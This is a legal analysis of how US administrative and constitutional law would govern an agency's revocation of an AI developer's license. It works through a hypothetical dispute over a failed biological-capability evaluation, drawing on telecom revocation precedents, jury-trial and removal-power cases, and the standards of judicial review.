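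Even if the statute uses the words that trigger section 554, one of the section's exceptions may apply. One covers decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An AI agency could argue that revoking a license over a failed safety test falls under this exception. The exception makes sense when a test has a settled method and a clear result, as a breath test does. Evaluations of AI models require many disputed choices about prompts, safeguards and scoring, so Oxbow could reply that the decision rests on the agency's interpretation as well as the test. It isn't clear who would win, and Congress should say whether the exception applies. Another exception covers "military or foreign affairs functions", which the government might invoke if it presented the revocation as a defense measure.

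Even formal adjudication does not give Oxbow a general right to demand documents from the other side before the hearing, known as discovery. That right has to come from the licensing law or the agency's rules. The administrative law judge, whose legal status is now in dispute, decides the case first, but the heads of the agency can review the record afresh and reach the opposite result.

Under Section 557, a party that knowingly lobbies a decision-maker in private about the merits may also have to show why it should not lose the case for doing so. A developer used to calling senior officials directly would have to stop once the agency scheduled the hearing.

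### Who has to prove what

Section 556(d) puts the burden of proof in a revocation on the agency, "except as otherwise provided by statute". The Supreme Court interpreted "burden of proof" in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Labor Department had a rule that when the evidence about a coal miner's lung disease was evenly balanced, the miner won benefits. The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, holding that the burden of proof is a burden of persuasion, so the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The miners bore the burden because they were seeking benefits. In Oxbow's case the agency is seeking the revocation, so evenly balanced evidence would favor Oxbow.

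In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Securities and Exchange Commission had to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the facts are more likely than not. The Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from his field for fraud, and he argued that so severe a penalty required "clear and convincing" evidence. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had required clear and convincing evidence before the FCC could revoke an AM radio license, but the FCC says *Steadman* removed the basis for that ruling.

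In practice, the protection for a company that could lose its whole business depends more on what the agency must prove than on the low standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence. If an AI law allows revocation when a model "poses an unreasonable risk," the agency must show that the risk probably exists, not that a disaster is probable. A one percent chance of a catastrophe could be unreasonable, and the agency could prove by a preponderance that the chance is that high.

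Congress could put the burden on the developer instead, since section 556(d) allows exceptions by statute. The Constitution would probably permit this. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), a welfare case, the Supreme Court said that outside criminal law, who bears this burden is "normally not an issue of federal constitutional moment".

Developers know their models better than any agency does and hold the training records, which is a good reason to make them prove safety. But no finite set of tests can show that a model will never help anyone do something terrible. If Oxbow had to prove that, an agency could revoke its license by raising a doubt that Oxbow couldn't remove.

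One compromise is to split the burden of proof, as pesticide regulation does. When the Environmental Protection Agency moves to cancel a pesticide's registration, its rules require whoever wants the cancellation to present an affirmative case first. The company that wants to keep selling the product then has the final burden of persuasion. In an AI case, the agency would need to present credible evidence of a specific dangerous capability before Oxbow had to answer. That seems fairer than requiring Oxbow to disprove every possible danger, and it still makes Oxbow responsible for explaining its own product.

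### How China Telecom lost its license on paper

The best modern example of a revocation without a live hearing is the case of China Telecom (Americas) Corporation, an American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned telephone company. Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to get FCC authorization before it operates interstate or international lines. China Telecom received its first international authorization in 2001. In 2007 it promised the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that it would take "all practicable measures" to protect American customers' records, and the FCC made those promises a condition of the company's international authorizations.

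Most of the dates below come from the FCC's order and the opinion by Edwards (2022) in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. S&P Global (2021) reported the refusal of a stay.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 9, 2020 | Justice, Homeland Security, Defense and other departments recommend revocation |
| April 24, 2020 | FCC staff give China Telecom 30 days to show why proceedings should not begin |
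| June 8, 2020 | The company answers with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits |
| December 10, 2020 | The FCC opens revocation proceedings |
| December 23, 2020 | The company asks the Fourth Circuit to review that decision |
| March 1, 2021 | The company files a second long response, after more than 150 public comments |
| May 10, 2021 | The Fourth Circuit dismisses the case because the FCC has taken no final action |
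| October 26, 2021 | The FCC votes to revoke, and releases its order on November 2 |
| November 15, 2021 | The company petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| December 2, 2021 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the revocation |
| January 2022 | The company's deadline for ending the services arrives |
| December 20, 2022 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the revocation |

The FCC conducted the whole proceeding in writing. In its court brief, China Telecom Americas (2022) argued that it should have had discovery and a neutral adjudicator. The FCC had answered that section 214 prescribes no procedure for revocations, and that the trial-type rules for radio licenses come from a different part of the act. A trial might also have required testimony from officials at other agencies. The FCC saw little value in a hearing before a judge, since the commissioners would have reviewed the judge's decision for themselves.

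The D.C. Circuit agreed unanimously. Edwards applied the *Mathews* factors and accepted that China Telecom had a significant interest in its authorizations. But the company did not dispute the most important facts, including that the Chinese government ultimately owned it and that it had the technical ability to monitor and disrupt American communications. It disputed what those facts meant, and the court did not think live witnesses would help with questions of law and policy. The court also gave great weight to national security.

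China Telecom's argument under section 558(c) also failed. The court said the company had not effectively refuted the government's argument that the public-interest exception applied. It then held that the FCC had met the section's requirements anyway, by giving the company several chances to respond. China Telecom could not comply because nothing it offered could resolve the concern about who owned it.

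This decision is encouraging for an AI agency, but it gives little support to one that revokes a license overnight. More than 18 months passed between the first order to China Telecom and the revocation, and the company filed two rounds of evidence in that time. Oxbow would also be in a much stronger position if it disputed the central facts and could name the witnesses it wanted to question.

After the FCC revoked its license, China Telecom planned to keep offering private services in the United States that it considered outside the license, according to Reuters' *China Telecom plans to continue some U.S. services after FCC revokes authorization*. An AI law would need to specify whether a developer without a license may still run its model internally or for one private client.

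### Pacific Networks and later carriers

Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which sold business networking services and international calling cards, went through almost the same process. The FCC ordered them to explain themselves in 2020, opened full proceedings in 2021 and revoked their authorizations in March 2022. On August 15, 2023, the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Katsas, 2023), rejecting the companies' demand for a live hearing in two sentences that cited *China Telecom*.

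The carriers also complained that the FCC had put the burden of proof on them. Katsas replied that the agency had "amply proved" its facts. The case therefore gives little support for shifting the burden to a license holder when the evidence is close.

His reasoning on milder measures is more useful to an AI agency. The carriers wanted a new agreement with the government instead of revocation. But the FCC had asked them to name the senior managers of every company with a large stake in them, and they named only those of their direct parent. They also left the Chinese government out of their ownership chart. The FCC concluded that it could not rely on promises from companies that had misled it, because it could not monitor everything they did. If Oxbow gave evasive answers to the first warning letter, it might likewise lose its best chance of a settlement.

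The Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024) followed both decisions on the written hearing and section 558(c), but the panel split 2–1 over whether the FCC could revoke at all. The majority held that the power to grant certificates under section 214 implies a power to revoke them. Judge Bea dissented because section 214 never mentions revocation, and he would have restored the company's authorizations. Congress could prevent the same dispute over AI licenses with one sentence expressly authorizing the agency to revoke them.

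Some of these cases end without a ruling. In October 2025 the FCC began a similar process against HKT, a Hong Kong carrier. A year later HKT agreed to halt its American operations, according to AsiaOne's *Hong Kong telecom company agrees to halt US operations under pressure* (2026).

### A hearing over disputed safety tests

Suppose Oxbow's license forbids it to release any model that scores above 50 on the agency's test of how much a model can help with biological weapons. The agency's evaluators give Oxbow's newest model a 62, though Oxbow had measured 38. The agency suspends the license. Because the law contains the words "on the record," the agency must hold a formal hearing before it can revoke the license.

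Part of the gap arises because the evaluators switched off Oxbow's request filter and gave the model ten attempts at each task, while Oxbow left the filter on and counted only first answers. The judge can decide from written arguments whether the limit of 50 applies to the bare model or to the service customers use, because that is a legal question. The two sides also disagree about the scoring. Three biologists graded the answers for the agency, and one gave much higher marks than the others.

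Everything the agency relies on must go into the record, so Oxbow will see which version the evaluators tested, their settings, the model's answers and the grading instructions. Even in an informal proceeding, *Ralls* and *Hesai* would probably entitle Oxbow to the unclassified evidence. Earlier test runs in which the model scored lower might help Oxbow more, but the agency has no reason to offer them. Oxbow should ask for those runs specifically, because China Telecom lost its discovery argument partly because it did not identify any unclassified information that it had sought and not received.

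The agency has a fair reason to keep the test questions private. If Oxbow's engineers saw them, they could train the next model to pass without making it safer. The judge could let Oxbow's outside experts see the questions but forbid them to share the questions with the company's staff.

Oxbow has a strong case for cross-examining the three biologists, because their opinions produced the score and they disagreed. It should also be able to question the lead evaluator about why the model got ten attempts. It does not need to cross-examine anyone about whether the filter was on, since the computer logs will show that. If the graders work for an outside laboratory, the agency may need subpoena power to bring them in, which the licensing law would have to provide. If another AI model did the grading, Oxbow would need access to that model and its instructions to repeat the scoring. The judge might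 well learn more from a second test by a laboratory that both sides accept than from a week of testimony.

Oxbow will want to keep its filter design and training methods secret. The agency can publish the record without them, as the FCC did with China Telecom's business information, but the rest of the government may still see them. China Telecom objected when the FCC planned to give its confidential exhibits to the Justice Department. The Fourth Circuit refused to intervene in January 2021, and FCC staff handed over the exhibits. Oxbow might reasonably worry more than China Telecom did if the department receiving its material was also helping a rival developer. A protective order should limit who can read the material and what they can use it for.

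The model's correct answers are the hardest material to handle, because the government might classify them. In China Telecom's case, the FCC said the unclassified record was enough by itself, and the D.C. Circuit relied only on that record. The judges also read the classified material privately to check whether any of it helped the company, and found nothing that did. They never decided whether China Telecom had a right to see it. JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company's challenge to FCC revocation* (2022) explains that the court dismissed that dispute as moot once it had upheld the revocation on other evidence.

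Having a judge read the evidence privately would work less well for Oxbow. A judge can notice a document that contradicts the agency, but probably wouldn't notice that a biologist has given full marks to a protocol that would fail in a laboratory. Oxbow needs at least one expert with a security clearance who can read the answers and respond to the grading. If the agency's case depends on those answers, the licensing law should guarantee that such an expert can take part.

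Suppose the judge decides that the limit applies to the bare model, so the evaluators were right to switch off the filter. But the judge also finds that the grading was so inconsistent that the true score is as likely to be below 50 as above it. The agency has failed to meet its burden of proof under *Greenwich Collieries*, and Oxbow keeps its license. If Congress had put the burden on the developer, Oxbow would lose on the same findings.

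## Can the agency decide the case itself, or must a judge or jury?

The agency ran the disputed safety tests, brought the case against Oxbow and employed the judge, and its heads could overrule that judge. Oxbow might object that the agency is biased, that the Constitution entitles it to a jury, or that the officials deciding its case hold their posts unlawfully. If releasing a model counts as speech, Oxbow can also argue that it should get before a court quickly.

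### When an agency is too biased to decide

The leading case on bias, *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), concerned the license of Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical board suspected him of practicing under a false name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic. The board held a closed investigative hearing, then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his license. A lower court stopped the board from judging charges it had investigated, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

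Justice White wrote that courts presume "honesty and integrity" in officials who decide cases, so a challenger must show a real risk of bias or prejudgment. A judge may issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial, because finding enough evidence to proceed differs from finding guilt. Oxbow therefore gains little by pointing out that the same agency tested its model and will decide its case.

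A financial interest is much stronger evidence of bias. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board, whose members all had independent practices, was trying to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for a corporation. The members might have gained the corporation's customers, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that this disqualified them. An AI agency could easily have the same problem, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them own stock in a developer or hope to work for one. The agency can mostly avoid it with strict rules on who may decide cases.

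Prejudgment can also disqualify an official. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the D.C. Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decision because the chairman, while the school's case was before him, had given a speech that seemed to condemn its advertising. An AI commissioner may say that frontier models are dangerous, but should hear Oxbow's answer before saying that its model failed its test. If a commissioner publicly called a revocation final before the formal process began, as Secretary Hegseth did with Anthropic's exclusion, the developer would have a good claim of prejudgment.

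### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors, heard the case itself, fined him and his firm $300,000 and barred him from the industry. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury before he had to pay such a fine.

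*Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan research office, the Congressional Research Service, explains that a jury is available for claims that are "legal in nature". These are the kind heard by the old English courts of law rather than the courts of equity, which sat without juries and mostly issued orders such as injunctions. The remedy matters most in deciding which kind a claim is. A civil penalty is a legal remedy because it punishes wrongdoing, and the SEC's claim also closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit.

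Congress can still send some disputes to an agency under the "public rights" exception. The Court has never fully defined the exception, which includes tax collection, immigration, public benefits and patents. According to SCOTUSblog, the SEC argued that its case qualified because the government was suing on the public's behalf. The Court disagreed because courts had heard fraud claims since before the country's founding. It distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers under workplace safety rules, because those rules resembled "a detailed building code" and did not derive from the common law.

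Two years later the phone companies AT&T and Verizon tried to extend *Jarkesy*. They had sold customers' location data through intermediaries, and the FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect it. Both paid and then sued. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. If a company ignores such an order, the Justice Department must sue within five years to collect the money and prove the whole case to a jury, which owes the FCC's findings no deference. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties out of a person's wages.

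An AI agency cannot defend a revocation this way. Oxbow can safely ignore a nonbinding fine, but once its license is revoked, every further sale is illegal. The agency must therefore show that revocation does not require a jury at all.

The FCC's system would still be useful for fines in an AI law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), Congress could copy it if an unpaid fine carried no interest or penalty and the agency could not use the order imposing the fine against the company in other matters. The agency then could not refuse to renew Oxbow's license merely because Oxbow had not paid a fine. It could still consider the underlying violation, as long as Oxbow had a new chance to contest the facts.

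### Is revocation different from a fine?

The agency has good arguments that it can decide the case itself. A revocation collects no money and controls what the company does next, so it resembles an injunction. The Supreme Court wrote in *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938) that revoking "a privilege voluntarily granted" is characteristically free of the punitive element found in criminal law. Agencies were also suspending and revoking licenses long before fines became their usual sanction in the 1970s. And in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Court let the Patent Office cancel a patent without a jury, treating the cancellation as a second look at a government grant.

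Oxbow would answer that some revocations are plainly punishments. Suppose it hid a bad test result two years ago, has since replaced the managers responsible, and now sells a model that everyone agrees is safe. Revoking its license for hiding that result would not make the current model any safer, although the agency could reasonably say that it no longer trusts the company. Oxbow could also distinguish patents, which exist only because the government grants them, from a model it built itself.

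Oxbow's best recent authority is *Intuit v. FTC*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in March 2026. The FTC had barred the maker of TurboTax for twenty years from advertising its products as free. There was no fine, so the Seventh Amendment right to a jury did not apply. But the court held that Article III of the Constitution, which creates the federal courts, reserves traditional private disputes for judges, whether the remedy is legal or equitable. It held that deceptive advertising was close enough to fraud, a traditional private dispute, for this rule to apply. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Under this theory, Oxbow could demand an independent judge, if not a jury, before losing its license.

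The answer may therefore depend on why the agency revokes the license. If Oxbow's model scored above a technical limit, the closest case is *Axalta v. FAA*, in which the Third Circuit let an aviation agency impose a $1,900 fine for breaking detailed rules on shipping flammable paint. If the agency accuses Oxbow of faking its results, the case looks much more like fraud. If Oxbow broke a written promise to the agency, it could cite *Sun Valley Orchard v. Department of Labor*, in which the same court compared a fine for breaking a job agreement to a contract suit and ruled that the agency could not decide the case itself. The Supreme Court has agreed to review *Sun Valley*, and its decision could change much of this.

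In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states the Fifth Circuit covers, an agency may not be able to decide even safety cases itself. On June 30, 2026, in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. HHS*, the Fifth Circuit required a jury for a $19,192 fine against a shop for selling an unauthorized vaping product, comparing the case to old lawsuits over "bad provisions or wine." A developer could combine that ruling with *Intuit* to argue that only a court may revoke a license over a dangerous model. The argument is a stretch because neither case involved a license, but a judge in that circuit would have to take it seriously.

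Elsewhere, the few rulings on license-like sanctions favor agencies. After Michael and David Sztrom settled an SEC lawsuit in federal court, the agency sought to ban them for life from the investment-advice industry in its own proceeding. Judge Christopher Cooper refused to stop the proceeding because *Jarkesy* limits civil penalties but not non-monetary bars, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). Venable, another law firm, adds in *Federal Court Upholds SEC's Ability to Pursue Industry Bars* (2026) that he relied on binding precedent older than *Jarkesy*. A higher court would have more freedom to reconsider that precedent.

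The Sixth Circuit could have done so in Eric Smith's case but did not. A private body that polices stockbrokers had barred Smith from working with its members and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution, and the SEC upheld both sanctions. The court would not consider his jury argument because he "failed to raise his constitutional arguments before the SEC". Oxbow should therefore object at its hearing, even if the agency's judge has no power to rule on the Constitution. The vape shop did this and won on appeal.

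An agency can probably revoke a license for failing a safety test without a jury, at least outside the Fifth Circuit. A modest fine may require a jury trial even though a revocation that ends the company may not. Arnold & Porter's *From ALJs to Article III* (2025) reports that some agencies are already choosing their charges to avoid punitive fines in their own tribunals. An AI agency might therefore revoke a license where a fine would have been enough. A workable system of fines would make this less likely.

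### Who appoints the judge, and who can fire the commissioners

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for Raymond Lucia because SEC staff had chosen the administrative law judge who decided his case. The judge had found that Lucia misled investors about a retirement plan called "Buckets of Money", fined him $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. The Court held that judges with such powers are officers of the United States, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint.

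Appointing the judges correctly is easy. If the AI agency stands alone, its head or commissioners should appoint them. If it is an office inside the Commerce Department, the Secretary should. But if the wrong official appoints them, every developer that objected in time could demand a new hearing before a different judge.

The law is much less settled on whether Congress may protect these judges from being fired. By statute, an agency can remove an administrative law judge only if a separate federal board finds good cause. The Fifth Circuit held in Jarkesy's case that this gave SEC judges too much protection from the president. The Supreme Court then decided only the jury issue and left the removal question open, as Heigis (2026) notes. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend these protections.

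The Supreme Court has since ruled that the president can fire the people who run most agencies without cause. President Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025 without claiming that they had done anything wrong, although the law allowed removal only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court upheld the firings six to three and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The majority classed making binding rules, suing in court and deciding cases in-house as executive power, which the president must control.

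A new AI licensing commission would almost certainly do all three, so Congress probably could not protect its members from removal without cause. The Court upheld that protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, but it relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A commission founded in 2027 would have no such tradition.

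*Slaughter* did not decide what happens to administrative law judges. The president's lawyers can argue that if in-house judging is executive power, the president must control the judges too. Defenders of the judges can cite older cases that let Congress protect lower-ranking officers from removal. Oxbow might not save its license even if it won this point. Under *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), an unlawful limit on removal does not automatically void a properly appointed official's actions, so the company would have to show that the limit harmed it.

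### What presidential control does to impartiality

After *Slaughter*, a president who dislikes Oxbow can fire any commissioner who votes to let it keep its license. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but warned about this kind of power: "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white." He described a business out of favor with the White House that survives one agency's investigation, then faces a new rule from a second agency and an in-house case at a third. Justice Sotomayor's dissent listed nuclear energy among the subjects that Congress and presidents had long kept at some distance from partisan politics, and supporters of AI licensing often cite reactor licensing as a model.

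Chief Justice Roberts answered that independent agencies were never really outside politics. He wrote that protecting them from the president often made them more responsive to Congress and left voters unsure whom to blame. That is a fair point about general policy, since voters can punish the president if an AI agency is too strict or too lax. It is less convincing for a single revocation, where the question is whether one company broke a rule and most voters will never hear the evidence.

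Oxbow could argue that a commissioner who could be fired over a vote has a personal stake in it. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court disqualified a mayor who tried liquor cases and received extra pay only when he convicted. But if the possibility of being fired disqualified an official, almost no agency head could decide a case, so a court would want evidence of actual pressure. Oxbow would have strong evidence if the president publicly demanded that the commission revoke its license and then fired a commissioner who hesitated.

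The older doctrine that agencies must follow their own regulations may help. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation alleged that the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it before the immigration appeals board ruled. The regulations required the board to use its own judgment, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a chance to prove that it had not. An AI agency could adopt a similar regulation for its judges, and developers could enforce it while it remained in effect.

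The APA's ban on private lobbying in formal hearings may also apply to the White House. In 1993, the Ninth Circuit applied it to the president and his staff in a case about logging and the spotted owl. The president's lawyers could now argue that *Slaughter* undermines that decision, because a president is entitled to supervise subordinates. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules like the APA's.

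Congress could also require votes from both parties before the commission revokes a license, another option that the research service raises. This would make a politically motivated revocation harder, but a president could fire the minority party's members and leave their seats empty. The commission might then be unable to revoke any license, including one for a dangerous model.

### Suing before the agency finishes

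*Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets a company challenge an agency's structure in court without waiting for a final decision. Axon, which makes police body cameras, had bought a competitor, and the FTC moved to undo the deal in its own tribunal. Axon sued in a federal district court, arguing that the commissioners and the agency's judge were unlawfully protected from removal and that the FTC should not both prosecute and judge. All nine justices agreed that the district court could hear these claims.

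Justice Kagan reasoned that going through a hearing before an unlawful decision-maker is itself the injury, and that an appeal years later can't undo it. Structural claims also have little to do with the facts of the case and fall outside the agency's expertise. The ruling allowed Axon to bring its challenge in federal district court, but did not decide whether Axon was right or automatically pause the FTC's proceeding.

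Oxbow could therefore sue early over how the agency appoints its judges. It probably could not sue early over a biased grader or a refusal to hand over test data, because those are ordinary complaints for the final appeal. Jury claims are harder to classify. In *Vaping Dragon* (2026), a district court accepted one while the agency's case was still pending. It ordered the agency to dismiss its complaint, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Vaping Dragon Breathes Fire*. In the Sztroms' case, the court held that the securities laws required some of the claims to go to an appeals court after the SEC had ruled. *Axon* interpreted statutes that did not mention structural claims. Congress could therefore reduce the uncertainty, and the delay that early lawsuits cause, by stating in the AI law where and when developers must bring such claims.

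### If releasing a model is speech

Free-speech law allows much less delay in licensing. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board, which admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule promptly.

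The Court later ruled on specific time limits. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In 1971 it upheld customs seizures of obscene material by interpreting the law to require that a court case start within 14 days and finish within 60 more. China Telecom's 18 months of written submissions would have been too long under either ruling.

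Mark and Scher read these cases to require clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last requirement is less certain for a business license. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned adult businesses, the main opinion did not require the city to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, partly because a business with a license at stake has a strong reason to sue. If the rules do not depend on the content of speech, as with permits for large gatherings in a park, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) requires only adequate standards and court review.

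Courts haven't settled whether any of this applies to AI models. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which instruct a machine and which no human can read as ideas. They think output is probably protected as the speech of the person using the model. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

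The closest licensing case favors developers but is not binding precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish encryption code that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was expression and that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel also limited its ruling to source code that people can read, so Mark and Scher doubt it would cover model weights.

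Even if a court accepted that release is speech, the reason for the revocation would matter. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, since the law had nothing to do with books. Revoking Oxbow's license because it left its weights open to theft looks similar. Revoking it because the model explains how to grow a pathogen is harder to separate from what the model says, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. They argue that the government could still win by showing that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling interest. Preventing biological attacks is about as strong an interest as the government could have, but it would not excuse a slow procedure. If *Freedman* applies, the agency could take the model offline briefly and would then have to make sure that Oxbow got a prompt court ruling.

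## How closely would a court check the agency's decision?

Suppose Oxbow has lost its formal hearing and asked a federal appeals court to review the revocation. The APA sets different tests for different parts of the agency's order, so the judges might decide one part for themselves and barely question another. The agency made four findings in this order.

| What the agency found | Kind of question | What the court asks |
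|---|---|---|
| The licensing law covers Oxbow's new model | Law | What does the statute mean? |
| The model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus | Fact | Could a reasonable person find this from the hearing record? |
| That risk is unacceptable | Policy judgment | Did the agency consider what mattered and explain its choice? |
| Oxbow should lose its license, not just pay a fine | Remedy | Does the law allow this sanction, and do the facts justify it? |

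### Whether the law covers the model

The licensing law covers any model "trained using" more than a set amount of computation. Oxbow made its new model by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training the small model took far less computation than the limit, but the agency also counted the computation used to train the larger model. Both sides accept the numbers and disagree only about what "trained using" means.

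For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the APA requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and sets no deferential standard for doing so, although it does set one for facts and policy. He reasoned that even an unclear statute has a single best meaning, which the court must find.

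At the oral argument, Justice Kagan used AI as an example in defending the old rule. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on AI, so it would expect an agency to fill the gaps. Her side lost, but Congress can still explicitly give an agency that job. Roberts noted that a statute may let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a program, or regulate under a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court then decides how far the delegation extends and whether the agency acted reasonably within it. One of his examples is a nuclear law that requires reports of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

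An AI law could likewise let the agency define "trained using" by regulation. Oxbow would then have to show that the definition is unreasonable or outside the agency's powers, which is much harder than offering a better reading. Barczewski's report for Congress, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), says lawmakers might respond to the ruling by writing more specific statutes or delegating authority more expressly, among other options. Mark and Scher point out that Congress must still supply an "intelligible" standard to guide the agency.

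Without a delegation, the agency can only try to persuade the court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight of an agency's reading depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. *Skidmore* may not help much. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court cited it with approval nine times in *Loper Bright* and then did not mention it in the following year. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 rulings for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. Where the court had to choose the best reading and found no delegation, agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which the court used *Skidmore* factors and 19 of the 34 in which it did not.

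A new AI agency could not cite a long record of consistent interpretation. But Roberts also wrote that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency issued it around the time Congress passed the law. The agency should therefore publish its view of distilled models in its first months, before it has a case against anyone.

### Major questions

Oxbow could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires especially clear permission from Congress for an agency to hold so much power over an important industry. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that AI approval rules will trigger the doctrine. They are probably right about any attempt to build a licensing system from older statutes. The Defense Production Act, for example, exists to secure supplies for national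 defense, and they doubt it could support limits on releasing models.

The major questions doctrine became less certain in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Max Sarinsky, who worked on a brief in the case, counts at least five justices who would apply it only if the claimed power is new, transforms the official's role and has great economic and political significance (*Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Notice & Comment). He also thinks most of the Court treats the doctrine as a guide to the best reading of a statute, not as an extra requirement the government must meet. His count involves some inference because no opinion on the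 doctrine won a majority.

Most of this argument would fail if a law expressly directed the agency to license frontier models and revoke those licenses, because the agency would be using its main power for its main purpose. Oxbow would have a better case if the agency's reading of "trained using" covered thousands of small distilled models that nobody in Congress had discussed, or if the agency revoked a license to protect jobs.

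### Whether the model has the capability

The agency's evidence is a trial in which 12 of 30 novices completed a set of laboratory steps with the model's help, compared with 5 of 30 without it. Oxbow ran its own trial of the same size, in which 8 novices succeeded with the model and 7 without it. The agency had to show at the hearing that the capability probably exists, but in court it needs only substantial evidence, which the Supreme Court defined in 1938 as what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". A judge who found Oxbow's trial slightly more convincing would still have to uphold the finding if a reasonable person could have been convinced by the agency's.

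In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Court said that this threshold "is not high". Biestek had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that plenty of jobs were still open to him, citing her own surveys of employers, but refused to hand them over because they were confidential. Six justices held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. They rejected a fixed rule either way, and said that refusing to share data might make an expert less believable in a particular case.

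An AI agency would cite *Biestek* if it kept its test questions secret. But *Biestek* involved a benefits hearing, which is informal and where nobody argues the government's side. In a formal revocation hearing, Oxbow has stronger rights to see and challenge the evidence. If the agency withheld the grading as well as the questions, Oxbow could argue both that its hearing was unfair and that nobody could reasonably trust the score.

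*Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) also requires the court to consider the evidence on both sides and to treat the administrative law judge's findings as part of the record. If the judge watched the agency's biologists testify and did not believe them, the agency's heads could still side with the biologists, but the court would examine that choice more skeptically. After a paper hearing, the court would probably apply the APA's ban on "arbitrary" decisions instead. For findings of fact, the D.C. Circuit has said since 1984 that the two tests require the same amount of evidence.

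### Whether the risk is unacceptable

The agency must predict whether a model's help with laboratory steps would carry over to a real attack, then decide whether the model's benefits justify that risk. No trial can establish how much danger the public should accept. Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, while openly acknowledging that nobody could prove this. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the instruction, because a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its field "at the frontiers of science".

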